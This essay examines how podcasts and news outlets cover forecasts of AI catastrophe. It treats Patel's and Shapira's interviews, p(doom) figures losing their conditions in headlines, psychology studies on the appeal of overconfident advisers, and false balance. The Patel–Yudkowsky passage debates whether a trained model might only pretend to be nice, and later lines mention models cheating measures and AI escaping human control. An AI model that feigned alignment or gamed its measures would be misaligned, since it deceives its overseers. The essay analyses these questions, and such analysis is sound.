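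Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster who focuses on AI, argues with his guests. In 2025 he questioned Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who expected slower progress than most of his guests. They told him that the Industrial Revolution needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower, and that very clever AI would likewise be only one of many changes. He then pressed them on why they thought it would take so long. In September 2026 he put three researchers in one episode, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), so that when one made a technical claim, the other two could dispute it. Few long interviews offer this, though they could. In the same episode he endorsed a product from xAI, Musk's AI company. There is no sign that sponsors affect his questions, but a show about AI will attract advertisers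 from the industry.

Shapira started Doom Debates in mid-2024 to spread concern about extinction and improve the debate about it. On the funding site Manifund, he calls himself an "AI x-risk alarmist" (x-risk means existential risk). He gives a p(doom) of about 50 per cent over roughly 20 years, and says anything between 10 and 90 per cent would be reasonable. In February 2026 he told a group of video makers that he invites people who know about advanced AI, asks why their p(doom) isn't at least 50 per cent, and tries to change their minds (Shapira (2026), in *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*).

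Shapira's test is much tougher than Fridman's but uneven, because a guest with a low p(doom) has to defend it against a host who thinks anything under 10 per cent is "kinda crazy". He does question people on his own side. The notes for his April 2026 interview with Helps on *Doom Debates!* advertise a p(doom) of 70 per cent by 2100, but they also list a later segment in which Helps gives only 5 per cent by 2040. Anyone who saw only the first figure would think Helps far more worried about the near future than he is.

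Doom Debates has a small audience. Shapira told the video makers that he had 150,000 YouTube subscribers but only about 2,000 hours of viewing per video. If the average viewer stayed for half an hour, that would be

2,000 hours ÷ 0.5 hours = 4,000 viewers

so the number of subscribers says little about how many people watch. By the time of his appeal later in 2026, the show had over 20,000 hours of YouTube viewing and 10,000 podcast downloads a month. He estimates that people spend about 25 times as long watching and listening to Patel's. At that ratio Patel would have something like half a million hours a month, though this is a competitor's guess.

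### An argument followed from question to answer

Patel interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky for about four hours the day after TIME published Yudkowsky's March 2023 call to shut down AI development. They disagreed about, among other things, whether a model trained on human writing would end up with something like human motives. This matters because, if it would, a very capable AI might care about people even if no one had solved alignment.

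Patel said that to predict the human writing in its training data, a model must simulate the thoughts and feelings that produced it, so training should begin from something like human psychology. Yudkowsky answered that an actor who plays a character does not become that character. Patel thought a child was a better comparison, since a child told to be nice will more often become nice than fake it for 20 years. Yudkowsky said the child would have to be imitating an alien, and added that he had learned to pretend when his parents raised him as an Orthodox Jew.

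Patel pointed out that most children keep their parents' religion. Yudkowsky replied that the religions we know are the ones that were good at keeping followers, and that an alien religion would lose more. So far they had mostly exchanged comparisons, and a listener could reasonably have felt that each was choosing those that suited him.

Patel then made a more technical argument. Training tends to favour simpler solutions, he said, and a system that pretends to be nice is more complicated than one that is nice, because it needs real motives underneath the false ones. Training should therefore remove the pretence over time. Yudkowsky dismissed this as wishful thinking. He said a language model learns to predict everybody on the internet, switching from one speaker to the next, rather than to be one person, and that turning into any one of them would make it worse at predicting them all.

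This is a decent reply to the claim that the model becomes a person, but it doesn't show that the model's goals, if it has any, would be bad for people. An obvious next question was whether the reply still holds after the first stage of training, when companies train their models further to behave as one consistent assistant. That assistant is closer to Patel's child than to an actor with a million parts. Yudkowsky could have answered that the assistant is just one more part. A second researcher on the podcast might have asked the question, and might have known what experiments had found.

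Patel's best question was about Yudkowsky's confidence. He said that nobody, including Yudkowsky, knows what happens inside these systems, so perhaps the training works. Yudkowsky expected it to fail as models became smarter, because a system that can predict how a clever person plans must be able to plan at least as well. He admitted that "this is not airtight logic". Patel then said that being wary is different from having no hope. When Patel suggested that a model might keep people as a source of data, Yudkowsky answered that each extra detail makes a story less likely, and that without people there would be nothing left to predict.

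The first half of that answer is true of any detailed story, including one of catastrophe. Yudkowsky holds that human survival is a narrow target and that almost any other goal would miss it. That may be right, but he needed to prove it, and a patient listener could notice that he didn't do so in this exchange.

These exchanges took about 13 minutes. A news story would more likely have quoted Yudkowsky's remark, early in the interview, that "I think we are all going to die", which a reader can only trust or distrust. The interview shows which steps his conclusion depends on, where he conceded points, and that Patel doubted Yudkowsky's certainty more than the danger. So the listener can assess the argument much better, but still can't check how strongly training favours simple solutions, because neither man gave the evidence needed.

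The long format also makes the argument easy to miss. In the notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Patel directs people who want the heart of the conversation to the 69 minutes between 2:35:00 and 3:43:54. He also jokes that he spent four hours thinking of reasons why AI might not kill everyone while Yudkowsky explained why he was wrong. A listener who takes the joke seriously will believe Yudkowsky won before hearing the episode, although three sentences later Patel mentions the reasons he still thinks doom is unlikely.

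### What a transcript is good for

Patel publishes transcripts, so critics can quote the exact answer they object to. This may be the best thing about the long interview as a source of knowledge. After Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, came on the show in November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) commented on Christiano's claims point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Patel had summarised one of those claims as a one-in-three chance that within a year, without any slowdown, there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Readers can check in November 2027 whether this happened, but neither outcome would prove a one-in-three forecast wrong.

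Mowshowitz remarks that this episode, more than usual, gave Christiano a chance to explain his view and deliver an urgent message. Even an argumentative host sometimes lets a guest speak with little challenge. The later commentary raises some of the objections the host didn't, but it reaches only people who look for it, and Mowshowitz's readers probably followed the subject already.

Shapira's show notes link to another example, a written set of objections to a different Yudkowsky interview, "We're All Gonna Die". A ten-second quotation contains too little to refute at length.

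A podcast also benefits from returning to a question over several years. On November 27, 2026, more than three and a half years after the Yudkowsky interview, Patel brought together Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. An important point they debated was how well future AIs would treat people, and how much it matters that present ones mostly seem nice. Patel had in effect asked Yudkowsky the same question when there was far less experience to draw on. Erdil and Kokotajlo did not settle it in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), but a listener who heard both episodes would know what the dispute is about.

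### A debate for $10,000

In spring 2026 an anonymous X user whose name began with "47" offered $10,000 to debate Yudkowsky. An escrow company held the money and would pay Yudkowsky if he turned up. In *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, a livestream from May 1, Shapira (2026) said that Yudkowsky did not need the money but had set the sum so that a challenger could prove the debate mattered to them. Both sides accepted Shapira as host. He put the debate on his personal YouTube channel, not on Doom Debates, and received a $100 donation from the challenger.

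Shapira did not know who the man was. On the livestream, he gave an AI model a screenshot of the donation, and the model guessed that the donor was rich and lived in Europe or Australia. Shapira later described him as an anonymous AI director. Viewers therefore could not check the man's employer, qualifications or record, and could judge him only by his arguments.

That might have been an interesting experiment, but the two made few arguments. The challenger forfeited at the start, then spent much of the time on whether Yudkowsky's warnings could lead someone to attack AI researchers. Yudkowsky condemned such violence. When the challenger objected that nobody can predict the future, Yudkowsky replied that you can be confident your lottery ticket will lose without knowing which number will win. This is a good reply to the general objection, but it supports a prediction of AI catastrophe only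 if good outcomes are as rare as winning tickets, which is the same gap Patel had found in 2023.

On his May 8 programme, Shapira reviewed the reaction, under headings that included the viewer comment "Five Minutes In, Already Unhinged", and reported that Yudkowsky wanted a second round. A booking producer would normally try to find out beforehand whether a guest had anything to say, but the payment showed only that the challenger was keen and could afford it. On a later livestream, Shapira offered a whole episode to anyone else who paid $10,000, perhaps half-jokingly.

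Shapira said on the May 1 livestream that he had once dropped a recorded debate because nobody had heard of his opponent and nobody would have wanted to watch the result. That is sensible for a show with limited time, but it means a guest has to be entertaining unless they are already famous.

### The people who don't come

Podcasts devoted to AI safety seldom host people who reject the premise that AI could cause human extinction. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, for example, rarely appear on shows such as AXRP or 80,000 Hours. A host who thinks extinction is the most important problem will mostly know people who agree, and a scientist who finds the idea silly has little reason to spend three hours discussing it. Those who do appear often dispute the question instead of giving a number, so a list of p(doom) figures from these shows would still leave them out.

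The effect can be large. Imagine a field in which half the researchers give catastrophe a 20 per cent chance and half give it 1 per cent. The average is 10.5 per cent. If nine out of ten guests come from the worried half, the average on air is

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 1% = 18.1%

A listener who averages what the guests say will overestimate the field's concern by more than seven percentage points, even though no guest has exaggerated and no host has misquoted anyone. These numbers are invented, and the real gap depends on what researchers believe.

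Doom Debates is a partial exception, since Shapira needs opponents. He has debated the economist Robin Hanson, whose p(doom) Shapira gives as under 1 per cent, and the political writer Richard Hanania, who finds the arguments for doom unconvincing (Shapira, in *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*). Noah Smith, the blogger who asked who gets to define the boundaries of expertise, has also been a guest. But these are people who enjoy arguing about the question, and two of the three are better known for writing about politics and economics than for work on AI. Many skeptical computer scientists would rather spend their time on other things than defend a p(doom) on YouTube, so a listener might wrongly conclude that skepticism comes mainly from outside the field.

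General shows with large audiences do better at getting prominent skeptics. Fridman, for example, has interviewed both LeCun and Marc Andreessen, but he questions them as gently as he does everyone else. Someone who hears LeCun one month and Yudkowsky another gets two confident cases, and neither man has to answer the other's best point.

Patel's recent debates cover a narrower range of views than their titles suggest. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two agreed. Both think society needs a serious plan for such AI. Hearing them together is useful for judging how fast AI might advance, but neither speaks for people who think the whole scenario is fantasy.

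### Listeners who feel they know the host

In *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* (1956), Horton and Wohl described how television viewers come to feel that they know a performer who has never heard of them, a one-sided bond they called "para-social". Podcasts seem well suited to producing the same feeling, since the host talks in the listener's ear for hours, often about himself. Fridman tells his audience about his low moods and his injuries, and mentions the injuries in advertisements for an electrolyte drink.

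Some of Shapira's donors write to him this way. One enjoys his programmes more than Netflix and thanks him for putting himself "out there" despite the hatred he probably receives. Another considers Yudkowsky brilliant but hard to follow, and values Shapira for making the ideas clear. Shapira chose these comments from donors for a fundraising appeal, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary listeners think. One viewer had given $150,000 of the roughly $200,000 the show had received by then.

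Some of this trust probably passes to the guests. If a friend introduces you to an expert, you assume that the friend has checked, and a listener may treat a favourite host the same way. But the fact that audiences like a host doesn't show that they trust the host's AI experts in this way. The risk of misplaced trust is greatest with warm hosts who don't check, because listeners feel that the guest has been recommended when nobody has assessed them.

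### When the host becomes the expert

Podcast hosts who interview experts for years can become people whom others interview. In *Human evolution and AI evolution (with Dwarkesh Patel)*, from December 2024, Spencer Greenberg interviewed Patel about how the development of AI resembles that of early humans. Patel then published *The Scaling Era*, an oral history of AI from 2019 to 2025. When he discussed the book in Limitless Podcast's *Dwarkesh Patel*, the host introduced himself as one of Patel's "big fans". Patel also gave his own forecast, a 60 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will arrive by 2040 (Limitless Podcast).

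On November 13, 2026, Patel publicly changed his mind about when superintelligence will arrive. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks this will speed up progress so much that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

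Patel's argument starts from mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. AI did this by working persistently on well-defined questions and connecting ideas from different fields, not by inventing new theories. That may disappoint mathematicians, but AI companies mainly care whether a new training method works. Patel thinks AI can improve AI without deep new ideas if it can try thousands of methods and measure the results. He also cites the testing organisation METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks at twice the rate of a year before.

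Readers questioned both Patel's argument and his experience. One, who used AI all day at work and saw no sign of what Patel described, asked whether he had a real job in which he did the same. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that he used AI daily and that whether he had a real job was "debatable". Cindy Wu objected, more convincingly, that the hard part of AI research is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat, and that Patel had skipped over it. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

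Patel could also point to his own research. His podcast had spent between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 on computing for a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and artificial text, which AI researchers work on without expertise in other subjects. In Goldman's terms, Patel began with a reputation for asking good questions and has been acquiring some of the knowledge needed to answer them.

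Some other broadcasters borrow other people's estimates. At the February meeting where Shapira spoke, the organiser asked each video maker for a p(doom). One said he lacked the technical knowledge to form his own, so he used 10 to 20 per cent, citing Hinton and a survey of researchers. Another had not thought about it enough to give a figure, and Shapira told him he should get one that day. The first man's answer was honest and fairly sensible, but if he repeats the figure to his viewers, some of them will count it as a separate opinion, although it comes from Hinton and the survey.

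Hosts who make forecasts can also be wrong in public. On another podcast, Shapira discussed his failed prediction about unemployment and explained why his guests almost never change their minds. Discussing the mistake is to his credit, and it gives listeners something besides his manner to judge him by.

Patel had spent a year and a half arguing that models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness, so he was not looking for an excuse to expect superintelligence. His change of mind counts for something, because a person who moves against his earlier public position has probably met evidence he found hard to dismiss. But he reached the new view partly by debating researchers, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working on the essay with him. Patel's view therefore adds only a little for anyone who had already taken those people's views into account. The essay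 is also about how soon superintelligence will arrive, so someone could accept all of it and still think, as Patel did in 2023, that doom is unlikely.

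## Do the media reward confidence and extreme forecasts?

Someone who listens to a four-hour interview can hear how a guest reaches a conclusion, but most audiences hear only the conclusion and how confident the speaker sounds. They often take that confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Psychologists have tested it with share tips, witness statements and guesses about strangers' weight, but the experiments described here do not deal with AI.

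### When people pay for certainty

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who each estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. According to an early account of the research, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both advisers were right about the same number of the 24 stocks, but two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. The students also thought this adviser knew more. In the last of the three experiments, confidence also affected how many correct calls students believed an adviser had made.

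Suppose each adviser had been right about 16 of the 24 stocks. A calibrated adviser would say "67 per cent" each time. An adviser who says "90 per cent" has no better information, and a client who relies on that figure will bet too much.

Competition makes this worse. In Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), advisers tried to sell their advice. They were overconfident even when each was paired with a single customer, and overconfidence helped them sell, but they became more overconfident when they had rivals. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reproduces a press report of an earlier presentation of the work. Over eight rounds, people guessing weights could buy advice from one of four advisers after seeing how confident each was, but not what each had guessed. More confident advisers found more buyers, so the advisers gave increasingly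 precise answers. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. A producer choosing among possible guests is in much the same position.

People do punish misplaced confidence if they find out about it. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), participants judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. They first believed the confident witness, but after learning that both had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the less confident one more credible. A 2008 follow-up by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argues that people trust confidence only until they have evidence of how well it matches a person's accuracy.

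The second experiment in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) varied how easily people could get that evidence. In it, 377 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of five strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. A fictional adviser then offered an estimate, with confidence averaging either 95 or 30 per cent, and participants could revise their guesses. The adviser was either right all five times or wrong all five times. One group learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, and another never learned. A third group could buy this information for one lottery ticket per photograph, when each photograph could earn them at most two tickets.

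The researchers measured how far people moved from their first guess towards the adviser's estimate:

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% of the way | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. With free feedback, people followed accurate advisers and rated the confident but wrong ones the least credible. Without feedback, they could not tell good advisers from bad ones.

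People in the third group could buy feedback, but only 35 per cent of those with a confident adviser ever did, compared with 53 per cent of those with an unsure one. So a confident adviser was more persuasive and also less likely to be checked. People who bought feedback showed no sign of being swayed by confidence, but since they chose to buy it, they may have been more careful to begin with.

People who hear a forecast of AI catastrophe are like the participants who got no feedback, because none is available. Forecasts about what AI will be able to do in two years are more like the condition in which participants could buy feedback. A listener can look up what a guest predicted in 2023, but it takes an evening, and Sah and colleagues' results suggest that people will be least inclined to do it for the guests who sound surest. In the free condition, the correction also came seconds after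 the advice, whereas a television audience that learns in 2030 that a forecast from 2026 was wrong may not remember who made it.

Experts can confidently give a probability, such as 20 per cent, without losing credibility for not claiming certainty. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated confidence from certainty by having some advisers give a probability, for example a 57 per cent chance that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, people preferred confident advisers but rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice.

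Audiences also differ. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation is highly certain. In Price and Stone's third experiment, however, students who enjoyed thinking hard seemed more drawn to the overconfident adviser. Both results may be right, because enjoying hard thinking is a different trait from stopping to question a first impression. But a serious programme can't assume that its audience won't be drawn to overconfident experts.

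### Why forecasters spread out

The experiments concern audiences, but forecasters have their own incentives. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists whose employers pay them partly for publicity. All the forecasters in the model have the same information, so any disagreement between them is strategic.

An earlier version of the paper, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, has the simpler algebra. Let x be a forecast of economic growth and μ the average of the possible outcomes. Let f(x) be the probability that growth turns out to be exactly x, and n(x) the number of forecasters who say x. If several of them are right, they share publicity worth P. A forecaster's expected pay is then

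base pay − s(μ − x)² + bP × f(x) / n(x)

where s is how heavily the employer penalises errors and b is how generously it rewards publicity. If b is zero, everyone forecasts μ. If s is zero, only the last term matters, and each forecaster looks for a value that is fairly likely but that few others have chosen.

Take 100 forecasters who all know that growth has a 50 per cent chance of being 2 per cent, a 25 per cent chance of being 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of being 3 per cent. If all of them say 2 per cent, each can expect 0.5P/100, or 0.005P. One who moves alone to 3 per cent can expect 0.25P, which is 50 times as much. Others will follow until nobody gains by moving, which happens when 50 say 2 per cent and 25 choose each of the other values:

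0.5P / 50 = 0.25P / 25 = 0.01P

A newspaper reader would see a profession divided three ways, although all 100 forecasters privately agree. When forecasters are rewarded for both accuracy and publicity, those whose pay depends more on publicity make forecasts farther from the middle.

To test this, Laster and colleagues used 1,197 forecasts of American growth that 129 firms and other organisations gave to the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators from 1976 to 1995. The researchers expected industrial corporations, which use forecasts for planning, to stay near the consensus, and independent consultants, who need to attract clients, to depart from it. The corporations' forecasts differed from the consensus by 0.37 percentage points on average, and the independent consultants' by 0.82. The consultants also made the largest errors. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than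 all but one of the 38 firms with long enough records to compare.

The pattern fits the model, but it doesn't prove that anyone deliberately skewed a forecast. Large corporations may have had better information, and unconventional economists may prefer to work for themselves. The type of employer explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far forecasts strayed. Still, the press gave forecasters a reason to stray. Business Week printed a profile and photograph of the economist whose forecast had been most accurate the year before. Reporters also had good reason not to embarrass the least accurate forecasters, since the firms supplied their forecasts for free.

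In this model, a forecaster has to be right occasionally and then profit from having held an unusual view. The model fits AI catastrophe poorly, because no forecaster could profit from having predicted one correctly. Laster and colleagues mention an alternative that fits better, the Rolodex hypothesis, named after the rotating card file in which reporters kept telephone numbers. On this view, an extreme forecaster gains publicity whether or not the forecast comes true, because a journalist who wants a range of opinion needs a reliable pessimist and a reliable optimist. If so, the same people should stay on the same side year after year. Many people in the AI debate do, but so would anyone who sincerely believed what they said, which means consistency alone can't show that someone is taking a position to get publicity.

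### The people who were right once

Economic forecasters at least have their predictions tested every year, but people remember some results much better than others. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so someone who weighs all the evidence will seldom predict one. Most such predictions come from people who overreact to a hunch or a single piece of news, so when an extreme event does occur, they are usually the ones who predicted it.

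They supported the argument with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts of inflation and interest rates from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. The data covered three years of quarterly forecasts, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The analyst who correctly predicted more unusual outcomes than anyone else, six in all, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5 per cent on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for the others.

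In the Harvard Business Review interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) gave the example of Sung Won Sohn, the forecaster who came closest in the last period studied. Sohn was one of the few to foresee high inflation, and he credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods. Denrell's co-author Christina Fang warns in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that forecaster-of-the-year awards may go to "a procession of cranks".

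A made-up example shows how the press can produce this result without printing anything false. Suppose 20 of 100 commentators predict an upheaval every year, the other 80 never do, and an upheaval comes once in 20 years. That year, newspapers celebrate the 20 who predicted it and mock the 80 who didn't, even though over the 20 years each of the 80 was right 19 times and each of the 20 only once.

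If a gifted commentator who predicts an upheaval only in the year it happens joins this group, all 21 people look equally brilliant that year. A reporter who picks one at random has a 1 in 21 chance of finding the one who knew something, although the previous 19 years of forecasts would identify that person at once. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows that judging forecasts only by the extreme cases can discredit skilful forecasters even when a statistician does the judging, so the problem goes beyond careless reporting.

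The best forecast in this example was a dull "5 per cent" every year. One way to score forecasts is to take the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 for an upheaval and 0 for none, and to average it over the 20 years. Lower is better:

- always "100 per cent": 0.95
- always "0 per cent": 0.05
- always "5 per cent": (1/20 × 0.95²) + (19/20 × 0.05²) = 0.0475

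A forecast of 5 per cent scores best, but it never produces a headline. Its score is only slightly better than that of a 0 per cent forecast, even though the two have very different implications for whether to prepare.

These findings may not fully apply to AI. Denrell would be suspicious even of two bold successes, but he and Fang studied quantities that go up and down, and a hunch about inflation can prove right by luck in any quarter. AI abilities have mostly moved in one direction, so somebody who expected faster progress than others did, and was right several times running, may have understood the trend. Judging forecasters still requires counting their misses, which are easy to lose. Hinton's advice about radiologists stayed in the record because he was famous. Newport doesn't name the engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away, so nobody can hold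 the mistake against that person.

### How a p(doom) becomes a headline

Many people in the AI debate state their forecasts as a p(doom), which suits the press very well. It is short, any interviewer can ask for it, and it lets a reporter line up several people by how worried they are. Axios did this in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation post, when it gave readers four estimates in quick succession:

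| Person | Figure | Outcome, as Axios described it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | "The risk" | None given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Next decade |

Hinton's estimate did have a time limit, of 30 years, when he gave it in December 2024. Leaving it out makes the comparison with Hubinger misleading. Suppose the risk stayed the same from one decade to the next. A 10 per cent chance of extinction in ten years would then become, over 30 years,

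1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 27.1%

Hubinger's figure looks like the lowest of the four, but on that assumption he is more pessimistic than Hinton. The assumption may well be wrong, since Hubinger might expect most of the danger within the next ten years. Readers need both dates to consider this question. Amodei's 25 per cent is the highest figure, but "really, really badly" could include disasters that most people survive.

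Very high figures lose their conditions in the same way, and in two cases the shorter version was more frightening. Yudkowsky's forecast reached the White House briefing room without the words "most likely", and the notes for Justin Helps's interview put his 70 per cent before his much lower figure for 2040.

A figure near zero can be just as vague. Shapira introduces Robin Hanson's p(doom) as under 1 per cent without saying what would count as doom or by when. A risk of under 1 per cent a year could add up to about even odds within 70 years, which is very different from under 1 per cent this century. Leaving out these details makes the forecast sound more reassuring than it may be.

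Some statements are conditional. Axios also quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment". If that happens, he added, most people could die. He gave no probability that anyone will build it that way, so his statement can't go into a table of p(doom) figures unless someone drops the condition.

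People outside the field also understand these numbers differently. Axios explains that among researchers a 10 per cent p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Other people hear a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because aircraft failure rates come from long experience of flying and a p(doom) comes from judgment. But the uncertainty is hardly reassuring, since an airline would not fly a plane whose makers said they had no idea whether it was safe.

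### Being sure that nothing will happen

In Laster and colleagues' model, these incentives push forecasters who want publicity away from the middle in either direction, so they don't favour only the people who predict disaster. Forecasters also have a theoretical reason to deny a danger outright. The investment writer Steve LeCompte summarises a 2007 paper in which Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler show that forecasters who compete with one another do best by stating extreme probabilities, including probabilities near zero.

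Suppose the honest estimate of the chance of some disaster within ten years is 20 per cent, all the experts say so, and the public will admire whoever turns out closest. A newcomer has the best chance of being admired by saying "0 per cent", even if he or she privately agrees with the experts. That forecast will be closest if nothing happens, which is 80 per cent likely, while a forecast of "100 per cent" has only a 20 per cent chance of being closest.

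Someone who dismisses AI catastrophe also seems to gain support every year that it fails to happen, but most of this support is an illusion. Compare a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent a year with a worried researcher who puts it at 1 per cent. After ten years without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the skeptic by a factor of

0.999¹⁰ / 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 1.09

That is almost nothing, because both expected to survive. But an audience that has heard ten years of warnings may still feel that the skeptic has won.

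Prominent skeptics can dismiss the danger and still get news coverage. TIME's first list included eight of them, including Marc Andreessen, who has no AI research record comparable to Hinton's, and Yann LeCun, who was listed again in 2026. But LeCun also has a Turing Award, and Andreessen is one of the best-known investors in technology, so nobody can say how much of the attention they owe to their certainty. The media may also not reward the two extremes equally. At the Guardian, the worst-case article drew far more readers than the best-case one. However, a cheerful forecast is not quite the same as a dismissal, which also involves a conflict with the experts who are worried. Settling the matter would require counting the p(doom) figures in the press and comparing them with the figures researchers give when a survey asks them all.

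### Moderate numbers and good arguments

Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is a problem for the claim that the media reward extremes. It is far from both 0 and 100, he surrounds it with admissions of ignorance, and it has probably had as much publicity as any other p(doom). One explanation is that the probability is moderate but the outcome, the death of everyone, is not. Most newspaper readers had never heard a respected scientist give that outcome a serious chance. The estimate may therefore seem extreme to the public even if it is ordinary among the people Hinton talks to.

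The other explanation is Hinton's prominence. A Nobel laureate who leaves Google can make news with a moderate figure, but an unknown researcher who says "somewhere between 5 and 30 per cent, depending on what governments do" probably can't. If so, people with no other claim to attention are under the most pressure to exaggerate. This is a guess, but it fits the economic forecasts, in which independent consultants strayed farthest from the consensus and large companies, which did not need the publicity, stayed close to it.

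A more basic objection is that confident people often have good reasons for their confidence. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier studies, where advisers expressed the confidence they actually felt, confidence often accompanied accuracy, so people may have been sensible to rely on it. The newer experiments deliberately separate the two, so they show that confidence can mislead, but not how often it does so outside the laboratory. Someone with a sound proof that advanced AI will escape control, or that it won't, should be confident, and it would be perverse to mark them down for it.

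In the dispute over AI catastrophe, though, well-informed people are confident on both sides. If one researcher puts the chance of an outcome by a given date at 95 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent, at least one of them is far too sure, and a listener can't tell which from their tone of voice. The psychologist Philip Tetlock could compare experts' fame with the accuracy of their political forecasts, but nobody can yet do that for forecasts of AI catastrophe. To judge whether someone's confidence is justified, a listener has to ask for the argument behind it, as Patel did with Yudkowsky.

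## What would balanced coverage of AI catastrophe look like?

False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or the relevant experts do not divide that way. A producer who wants a lively discussion of AI catastrophe can give equal time to one guest who is sure it will happen and another who is sure it won't. If few well-informed people hold either view, viewers will get a wrong idea of what experts think, even though the programme looks fair.

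### How balance misled newspaper readers about the climate

The standard example is American reporting on global warming. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) used a random sample of 636 news stories from the 3,543 on the subject printed between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Opinion pieces and letters were left out.

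Of the stories, 340 addressed whether human activity was warming the planet. Among these, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35 per cent reported both views but emphasised the human contribution, an approach Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to what scientists thought. About 6 per cent mainly cast doubt on the human contribution, and a similar share left the doubters out.

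In 1988 and 1989 most newspaper stories on climate change still agreed with the scientists. Equal treatment of skeptics became the norm in 1990, as the issue became more political and a small group of skeptical scientists and spokespeople became prominent. In a draft plan leaked in 1998, industry opponents of climate policy proposed to spend $600,000 on media relations and to measure their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. Reporters who added a skeptic to every story for balance helped raise that percentage.

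Reporters had a practical reason for balance. Boykoff and Boykoff quote earlier researchers who called it "a surrogate for validity checks", because a typical journalist has neither the time nor the expertise to test a scientific claim. A reporter with an afternoon to write about whether AI might escape human control has the same problem.

Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 stories about what to do about global warming. Of these, 78 per cent gave similar attention to cautious and urgent responses, which the study counted as bias too because scientists had called for immediate and mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that there was false balance about the science but objects that the study confuses scientific findings with policy choices. This is a good objection, because knowing how carbon dioxide warms the air doesn't determine how much a country should pay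 to emit less of it. Likewise, even if every AI researcher gave the same p(doom), governments could reasonably disagree about whether to halt the training of larger models.

### What readers take from two opposing comments

An obvious remedy is to print both views and add how many experts hold each. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether people can still be misled when they have the exact numbers. In his last experiment, 393 Americans each read one statement about economics, with a table of how a panel of leading economists had responded to it:

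| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Taxi passengers benefit when fares rise at busy times | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why American wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
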